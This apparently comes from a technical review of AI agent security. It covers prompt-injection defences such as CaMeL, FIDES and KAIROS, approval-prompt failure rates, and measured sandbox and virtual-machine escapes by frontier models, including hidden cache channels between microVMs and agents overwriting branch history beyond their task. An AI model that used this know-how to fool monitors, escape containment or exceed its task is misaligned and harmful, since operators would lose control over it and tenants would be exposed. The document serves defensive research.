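### Plans that an interpreter runs

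Another approach is to settle which actions the agent will take before it reads anything hostile. CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, turns the user's request into a program. Suppose the user asks for a summary of issue 745 in an email to her manager:

1. A planning model, which receives the request but not the issue, writes a short program that fetches the issue, has it summarised and sends the result to the manager.
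2. An interpreter, an ordinary program outside the model, runs the plan line by line and labels each value with its source.
3. When the plan calls for a summary, a second, quarantined model reads the issue. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the issue can distort the summary but can't add a step to the plan.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the values against a policy. It might refuse to send the email if the address had come from the issue text.

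*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says the plans use a restricted form of Python, which is familiar to developers but still has features that make programs hard to analyse. It suggests a simpler, purpose-built language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

The main drawback is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data is. Sending the summary is such a task, but fixing the failing test isn't, because the agent can't choose a file to edit until it has read the error message.

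Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the agent's data. Compared with no defence, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 47% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83% to 38%. The researchers left CaMeL out of a second benchmark because that benchmark's tasks require the agent to plan as it goes, and CaMeL uses a program that is fixed before the task begins.

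### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and keeps it attached as the data moves. Costa and colleagues use labels with two parts. Integrity is trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written the data, and confidentiality is public or secret, depending on who may read it. When a program combines data from two sources, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part.

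A language model combines everything in its context. Nobody can yet tell which parts of the input influenced a given output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. If the coding agent reads a secret configuration file and then a public web page, its context has the label

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

where ⊔ means "combined with". Suppose the policy lets the agent change the private repository only on the basis of trusted data, and send search queries only if its context contains no secrets:

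| What the agent has read | Label | Change the private repository | Send a search query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret file | Trusted, secret | Allowed | Refused |
| The web page | Untrusted, public | Refused | Allowed |
| Both | Untrusted, secret | Refused | Refused |

With both in its context, the agent can do neither, even if the query has nothing to do with the secret file. More detailed labels have the same problem. Suppose each file's label lists the people who may read it, and the agent reads one file open to Ana and Ben, one open to Ben and Chloe, and one open to Ana and Chloe. Only someone on all three lists may read the result, so nobody can. This is label explosion, in which labels become so restrictive that they no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

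FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, limits the problem by keeping data out of the model's context. It chooses its tool calls one at a time, although Christodorescu and colleagues group it with CaMeL as a system that expresses the solution as code. If a tool returns data whose label would make the context more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool. If a user asks it to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can fetch and send them without reading them. Before each call, FIDES checks the label of the decision to make the call separately from the labels of the data being passed, so the policy can allow a trusted decision to send untrusted text.

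If the model needs information about the hidden data, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so the policy may allow the agent to act on it. The coding agent can learn from one bit whether the tests passed, but not why they failed. Once it reads the full error message, which may include text from a stranger's library, its context is untrusted.

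With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a simpler labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Its guarantee covers only data that moves directly from one place to another, so an observer who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something from its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

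Some useful actions will break the rules even when a system tracks its labels carefully. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds of authorised exception. Declassification releases a particular secret, and endorsement treats particular untrusted data, such as documentation the agent needs to follow, as trusted for a stated purpose. A person or an automated process still has to decide when to grant these exceptions.

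### KAIROS: holding an action until its consequences show

KAIROS defers more of these decisions. Hempel and colleagues observe that legitimate work and the first step of an attack can look identical, so a monitor that must decide immediately will either refuse legitimate work or allow attacks. Their monitor can also hold an action while the agent continues working.

In the paper's example, an agent sets up a repository using a stranger's online guide. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks to tidy their code, but this one is malicious.

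1. The agent writes the hook. No rule forbids this, but the monitor can't trace the hook to a trusted source, so it puts the file in a copy of the project that only the agent can see.
2. The agent saves a version of the code, and the hook runs.
3. The hook tries to send the developer's key to an outside address, and the policy refuses the request.
4. A judge, called the decision oracle, reviews the sequence and rejects the hook. The monitor discards the held changes, so the hook never reaches the developer's own copy, and tells the agent that the write didn't take place.

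The monitor refuses any file change or network request that an explicit rule forbids. It releases any other action if the values that control it, such as the recipient of a message, come from a trusted source and the data it carries may go to its destination. It defers the rest to the oracle, which can't override a refusal and can be a person, another program or, as in the tests, a language model.

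KAIROS can keep a changed file in a separate copy and delay a request that changes something elsewhere while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the oracle has to decide whether to allow the request before it leaves.

KAIROS makes three guarantees about confinement, even if the agent is wholly hostile. Every effect that leaves the agent's environment passes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside can observe an effect that the monitor refused. These guarantees depend on a trusted host, a correct monitor, the absence of any unmonitored way out, and the assumption about the model provider described earlier.

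The guarantees don't cover whether the monitor releases the right effects. KAIROS identifies trusted and secret values by matching text, so it would miss a key the agent encoded before sending it. For these decisions, KAIROS therefore assumes that the agent may follow hostile instructions but doesn't deliberately disguise data.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, they found:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed during attacks |
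|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent, a policy on tool calls that a language model derives from the task | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything it would defer | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The last two rows indicate that the fixed policy provides nearly all the security, while the oracle lets the agent finish its work. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects without the oracle. Oracle calls raised token use by about 18% in those runs and 34% under attack, whereas CaMeL's developers report that it uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Holding files added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation.

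KAIROS did less well on harder tests. On the benchmark of open-ended tasks, it cut successful attacks from 38% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37% of tasks under attack, compared with 56% without a defence. Later steps often depended on an action that KAIROS was still holding. Against an attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. In most of these, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

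These benchmarks also simulate their tools, so KAIROS received named tool calls instead of the file operations and web requests it would receive in use. This avoided much of the semantic gap. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and no benchmark included an attack made up of steps that were each legitimate. KAIROS is the most promising of these designs for a coding agent because it doesn't need a plan in advance, but nobody has measured its decisions at a real boundary.

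### Human approval and its failure rate

Each of these designs leaves some decisions to a person, and approval prompts are already common in coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a language model that reviews tool calls in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six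 of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these figures, and the testers weren't working on their own code, where they might have been more careful. Other evidence also suggests that users review prompts poorly, though. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts.

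Another reason, besides fatigue, is that a prompt may not contain enough information for a good decision. The same study found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show just the raw command on a single line.

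Designers can ask fewer questions and make each one clearer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. *Options, Not Clicks* tested prompts that offer limited permissions, such as access to one folder, which reduce the access an agent gets from a careless "Always Allow". Participants granted lasting permissions of this kind 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting unrestricted ones under ordinary prompts.

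*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties each approval to a specific effect, as He and Yu do. Its system requested approval an average of 0.75 times per task on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. The paper cautions that approval protects only the effects for which the system requests it. It also cautions that limiting repeated requests gives an attacker fewer chances against an imperfect reviewer but does not improve the reviewer.

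Replacing the person with a classifier removes approval fatigue but makes part of the trusted computing base probabilistic. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so hostile web pages and the agent's own justifications can't directly influence it. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, the classifier missed 17%. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier for high-stakes infrastructure.

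### What a deterministic check guarantees

A deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. David and colleagues work out the consequences of governing an agent with such a check. In their example, a security firm has an agent test a client's websites. The contract permits two kinds of read-only request, sent only to the client's own sites and limited to 10,000 in total. Reports may go only to the firm's dashboard.

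The monitor compares each attempted action with the contract and with everything the agent has done so far. It refuses the next request if one of the client's pages redirects the agent to another company's site, or if hidden text on a page tells the agent to send its findings elsewhere. David and colleagues prove that every sequence of actions the monitor lets through satisfies the contract, however the model behaves, and a proof-checking program has verified the core of the argument.

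The proof assumes complete mediation and a correct description of each action. It doesn't cover the meaning of the content in a permitted request, information hidden in the timing of requests, or mistakes in the contract. The client's original instructions, for example, didn't mention redirects. Someone had to decide how the instructions should apply to them, and the proof would still hold if that decision were wrong.

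The coding agent's developer could write a contract that allows one push to one branch, with changes to only one folder. A change that hard-codes the answer the test expects would still satisfy that contract. To exclude it, she would have to specify what the function should return for every input, which is close to writing the function herself. She would do better to let the monitor enforce where the code can go, and to read the change herself before merging it.

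## How well sandboxes hold against capable agents

Most checks on an agent's actions rely on the agent staying inside its sandbox. An agent that takes over the host may be able to rewrite the policy, use the proxy's token and edit the logs. How likely this is depends on how good agents are at escaping, which researchers began to measure systematically only in 2026.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios. Each puts the agent in a container that deliberately includes a known type of security weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the agent's goal is to read a file on it.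 An agent that succeeds has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, which protects the researchers' own computers.

Four scenarios concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight concern the container runtime and the privileges it grants, and six concern the kernel. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 (an obvious mistake that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes) to 5 (a flaw that requires deep knowledge of the system). The agent is told to escape but not which weakness is present. Each model had five runs per scenario, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

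The first four rows of the table show the results as of March. The researchers tested the other four models soon afterwards, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Each scenario counts equally in the layer figures.

| Model | Token limit | Orchestration | Runtime | Kernel | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 5% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 25% | 35% | 17% | 27% |
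| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 73% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 75% | 37% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 30% | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 30% | 90% | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 25% | 93% | 67% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 65% | 93% | 87% | 84% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped every time at the two easiest levels, which consist mostly of configuration mistakes. They escaped in about 40% of runs at level 3 and hardly ever at levels 4 and 5. Each model solved two of the six kernel scenarios in at least four runs out of five, although Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that kernel-level exploits went unsolved.

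A low score doesn't always mean a lack of skill. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its token budget, often after requesting proof that it was authorised. There were also only five runs per scenario, so a model that failed all five could plausibly have a true success rate as high as 43%.

In the original runs, many of which cost around a dollar, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This trend is an average over many weaknesses, and a model may make no progress on one of them until it suddenly succeeds. An operator therefore can't conclude that an agent that failed a short test would also fail with more time.

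Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, escaped at least once in every scenario. Its larger budget probably explains some of its lead over the March models. In all 14 of its failed runs, its escape attempts crashed the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent. AISI keeps a second set of scenarios private, according to Help Net Security, and will need it now that one model has solved all the public ones.

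Every scenario in the benchmark contains a security hole, and nobody monitors the agent. Mythos Preview's 84% therefore measures how likely a capable agent is to find an operator's mistake or a missing patch, not how likely it is to escape from an ordinary container. Operators do make such mistakes. While developing the benchmark, the researchers left four unintended ways out, two through default login settings on the virtual machine, and the models found them. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

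### Virtual machines and microVMs

In August, Dinaburg (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work, had escaped a standard desktop virtual machine three times (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*). The third escape came after full updates.

He tested only his own development computer. Because he expected crashes, he started the agent outside the virtual machine and gave it login access to the inside, which left it some room to cheat. He had also turned off the host's protections against processor flaws, though the agent couldn't exploit those flaws reliably. The virtual machine monitor (VMM) was QEMU, the large general-purpose program that Firecracker's designers had set out to avoid. The first of the three escapes was incomplete because the host froze before the agent finished. The last relied on three previously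 unknown flaws and a fourth that developers had already fixed but that was still in his version of Linux.

Firecracker was the only target the agent failed to escape, according to issue *#344* of the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* reports that the agent still froze the whole host through flaws in the kernel's virtualization code. On a shared server, that would have stopped every other tenant's work.

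One failed attempt by one model is weak evidence that microVMs are safe, and a counterexample followed in October. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes how security researcher Paulos Yibelo gained full control of a host from inside a Firecracker microVM. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, outside both Firecracker and KVM. Yibelo ran Firecracker with full administrator rights and without the jailer that normally confines it. AWS said the flaw did not affect its services. People directed the research, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine, so it doesn't show what an agent would do alone.

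OpenAI has tested its own microVM sandboxes with teams of its most capable models, Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. The agents' goals were to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and notes on possible weaknesses, and ran the tests on separate copies of its infrastructure. The agents passed secrets between microVMs through shared hardware. In most of these tests, OpenAI had pointed them to the channel or told them how to use it. Most of the channels were slow. Tom's Hardware doesn't report whether any agent reached the internet or crossed the internal boundary.

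None of these reports describes an agent escaping unaided from a Firecracker microVM with its jailer on. A small VMM seems to make escape harder. However, Yibelo's result and the frozen host both came from the Linux kernel underneath, and a smaller VMM still runs on that kernel.

### Cheaper escapes and slower patches

Cloud providers already assume that a tenant may attack the host. They could still let strangers share a machine, partly because escapes were rare and difficult. Few tenants had the skill to find one, and providers could usually patch a known flaw before most attackers had a working program to exploit it.

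Agents weaken each of these conditions. Yibelo's company estimated the model costs of its research at under $700, excluding the researchers' time and expertise. If many tenants run the same capable model, the skill to escape is no longer rare among them. An agent still needs a reason to try, but a malicious web page or an impossible task can provide one.

The race to patch is easy to put in numbers. A host is exposed for

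(day the operator installs the patch) − (day a working exploit exists)

or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose developers announce a flaw on day 0 and the operator installs the patch on day 14. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, they are too late. If an agent needs one day, the host is exposed for 13 days.

One day may be plausible. About an hour into Dinaburg's test, the agent had written and tried an exploit for a flaw that had been public for a few weeks but had no published exploit. This attempt froze the host. Marchand and colleagues found that telling Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, although the same hint made little difference to GPT-5. A public announcement of a flaw gives an attacker much the same hint.

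Operators still have to wait for each organisation to release its patches. Yibelo disclosed the flaw he found in mid-October. By the end of the month, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs, according to iTnews. After installing a fixed kernel, the operator has to restart the host, which is disruptive if an agent is halfway through a 14-day session.

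### Two layers on one kernel

Operators often respond to doubts about one layer by adding another. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently.

Suppose that, in one session, a determined agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two layers. If the layers fail independently, the chance that it gets past both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that both layers rely on the same kernel, and that about half of each layer's 1% comes from kernel flaws that defeat both layers at once. Let c be the chance that the agent finds such a flaw, and a the chance that it gets past one particular layer some other way. The chance that both layers fail is

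c + (1 − c)a²

With c and a both at 0.5%, this comes to about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Each layer looks as strong as before, but the pair fails 50 times as often. If we treat 1,000 sessions as independent, the chance of at least one escape is just under 10% in the first case and over 99% in the second. More layers on the same kernel would hardly help, because the result can't fall below c.

Sandlock's rules inside an ordinary container are close to the second case, since the host kernel enforces both the rules and the container's isolation. Firecracker and its jailer are more independent, because an attacker who takes over the Firecracker process still has to get past the jailer's restrictions. But the host kernel enforces those restrictions, so a serious kernel flaw could undermine both Firecracker and the jailer.

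Red Hat (2026) set up an OpenShell sandbox inside a Kata virtual machine, so the two layers depend on different kernels. A flaw in the guest kernel could let the agent escape the sandbox but still leave it inside the virtual machine. However, both kernels are probably Linux and may contain the same bug. gVisor's Sentry shares no code with Linux, and a proxy on a separate machine doesn't share a running kernel with the agent. In July, OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its container.

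Layers with nothing in common can still fail together because the same agent attacks both. A 1% failure rate for each layer might be an average over many agents, of which one in a hundred can always beat both layers and the rest can never beat either. The second layer would then add no protection, because any agent that beat the first would also beat the second.

### Can any boundary contain a capable model?

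*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it. If this is right, the case for treating the model as untrusted is much weaker, because that approach puts all the trust in a trusted computing base (TCB) that the model will eventually break.

The paper argues that recent failures, including the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, do not show that containment is inherently ineffective, because the systems involved had not applied its principles across the whole boundary. It acknowledges that such boundaries are difficult to build and validate, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services. The Stack's reporting is consistent with this. An OpenAI engineer had argued in a conference talk that microVMs were clearly better than containers or gVisor for agents, but the weak point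 in July was a service that crossed the sandbox's perimeter.

The reply is convincing about that incident, but it is too easy to use as a general defence, because after any escape someone can identify the component that failed and call it an implementation error. Operators have to rely on implementations that exist, and sound principles are little help to them if all of those implementations fail.

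To test the two views against each other, researchers would have to define a proper implementation in advance. They could build a boundary with a small TCB, current patches and no shared services, and publish a list of its trusted components. Successive models, given the source code and large token budgets, would then try to break out. The researchers would record the cause and cost of every escape.

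The reply would be right if most escapes came from failures to follow the design, such as a late patch or a forgotten connection, and if repairs held against later models. But if each new model kept finding new flaws in the listed components, at a falling cost, the objection would be right in practice, whatever the merits of the principles.

Existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. SandboxEscapeBench can't settle it because its designers planted the weaknesses. Dinaburg's last escape and Yibelo's used unknown flaws in recent software, which favours the objection. But both systems relied on far more code than anyone could analyse, and Yibelo's lacked a recommended layer. OpenAI's tests are closest to the right experiment, since the agents had the source code and some tests began with an agent already in control of its host. However, OpenAI was testing its own product. The hidden channels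 in those tests don't clearly support either view, since shared hardware can leak information even if all the software works as designed.

The objection is weakest against boundaries that remove a resource altogether, because a model can't steal a token that was never on the machine, however capable it is.

### Scoring sandboxes

An operator who wants to compare products has little to go on, because vendors use the word "sandbox" for everything from a list of forbidden commands to a microVM. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy of March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for strength:

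- 0: nothing enforces the rule
- 1: the rule works only if the program in the sandbox cooperates
- 2: software enforces the rule, and the program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it
- 3: the kernel enforces the rule and nobody can undo it once it applies
- 4: the protected resource isn't in the sandbox at all

The taxonomy also scores how finely the operator can set each rule, from 0 to 3. Combinations of scores indicate which threats a product covers. For instance, a sandbox counts as protected against data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Few products do well on every layer, so the taxonomy lets an operator combine several products and take the highest score for each layer.

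This works well as a checklist. The developer who runs her coding agent in a microVM but leaves her code-host token in an environment variable would score 4 for compute isolation and very low for credentials, which correctly identifies her problem.

The scores are less useful for judging how long a boundary would survive an attack, because they describe the kind of mechanism and not its quality. Any microVM scores 4, so the flaw Yibelo disclosed would not have changed its score. Scoring the layers separately also hides their shared dependencies. If the host kernel enforces the rules for files, network and resources, one kernel flaw can take all three from 3 to 0.

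The project has scored 26 products, mostly from their documentation, and provides a program for checking the claims against a running sandbox. TechRadar's contributor points out that the taxonomy doesn't cover what happens after containment fails, such as shutting the agent down and replacing its credentials, or measure how quickly an alert reaches a person. When he tried to score OpenAI's evaluation environment from public disclosures, he found that most of the facts he needed were missing.

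A useful score would need a date and a description of the test. An operator would learn more from a statement that a particular model, given a particular budget and the source code, failed to escape from a particular configuration in September than from a score of 4. She would also know to ask for a new result when the next model came out.

### What operators can change

The most direct improvement is to expose less code to the agent. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that even an innocuous feature such as a display gives an attacker more to exploit. An agent that fixes tests needs no display, sound or USB devices. Edera, which sells a competing product, points out that Kata Containers uses QEMU by default. Someone who chose Kata for strong isolation may be running the kind of VMM that Dinaburg's agent escaped from.

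Patching has to become faster, for the host kernel as much as for the VMM. Many companies run older Linux distributions because these change slowly, and rely on the distributor to backport security fixes. tl;dr sec quotes Dinaburg's view that this backporting cycle is "simply too long" and that operators should assume such systems are vulnerable. Some fixes never reach the older versions because nobody has labelled the original bug as a security problem.

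Short sessions help with patching, since an operator can restart a host once its sessions have ended. They also limit how long an agent can search for a way out. Dinaburg's agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch, and success on SandboxEscapeBench rose with the token budget. But a limit on each session is weak if the agent can save notes for the next one, or if the operator runs hundreds of sessions at once. Marchand and colleagues found that in some scenarios, several short attempts might work better than one long one. The operator should therefore also track the total time and tokens used across all sessions.

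Sandbox crashes deserve more attention than they usually get, because capable agents often caused them during failed escapes. Dinaburg had to restart his computer by hand, but in a cluster the control software may automatically replace a crashed sandbox and give the agent another attempt. Operators can detect escape attempts with little effort by pausing the task after an unexplained crash and investigating the cause.

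A dedicated host, which runs only one owner's agents, keeps an escape from reaching other customers and removes the hardware channels between owners. It doesn't stop that owner's agents from communicating with one another, and it costs more than a shared server.

The developer's laptop is a poor host by this standard, because an agent that escaped the microVM would have access to her keys, her browser and every other repository. She could instead rent a small server, put only the microVM and a copy of the repository on it, and keep the token in a proxy on another machine. An agent that escaped would then control a server with almost nothing on it, though it could still misuse the proxy within the token's limits until she noticed and deleted the server.
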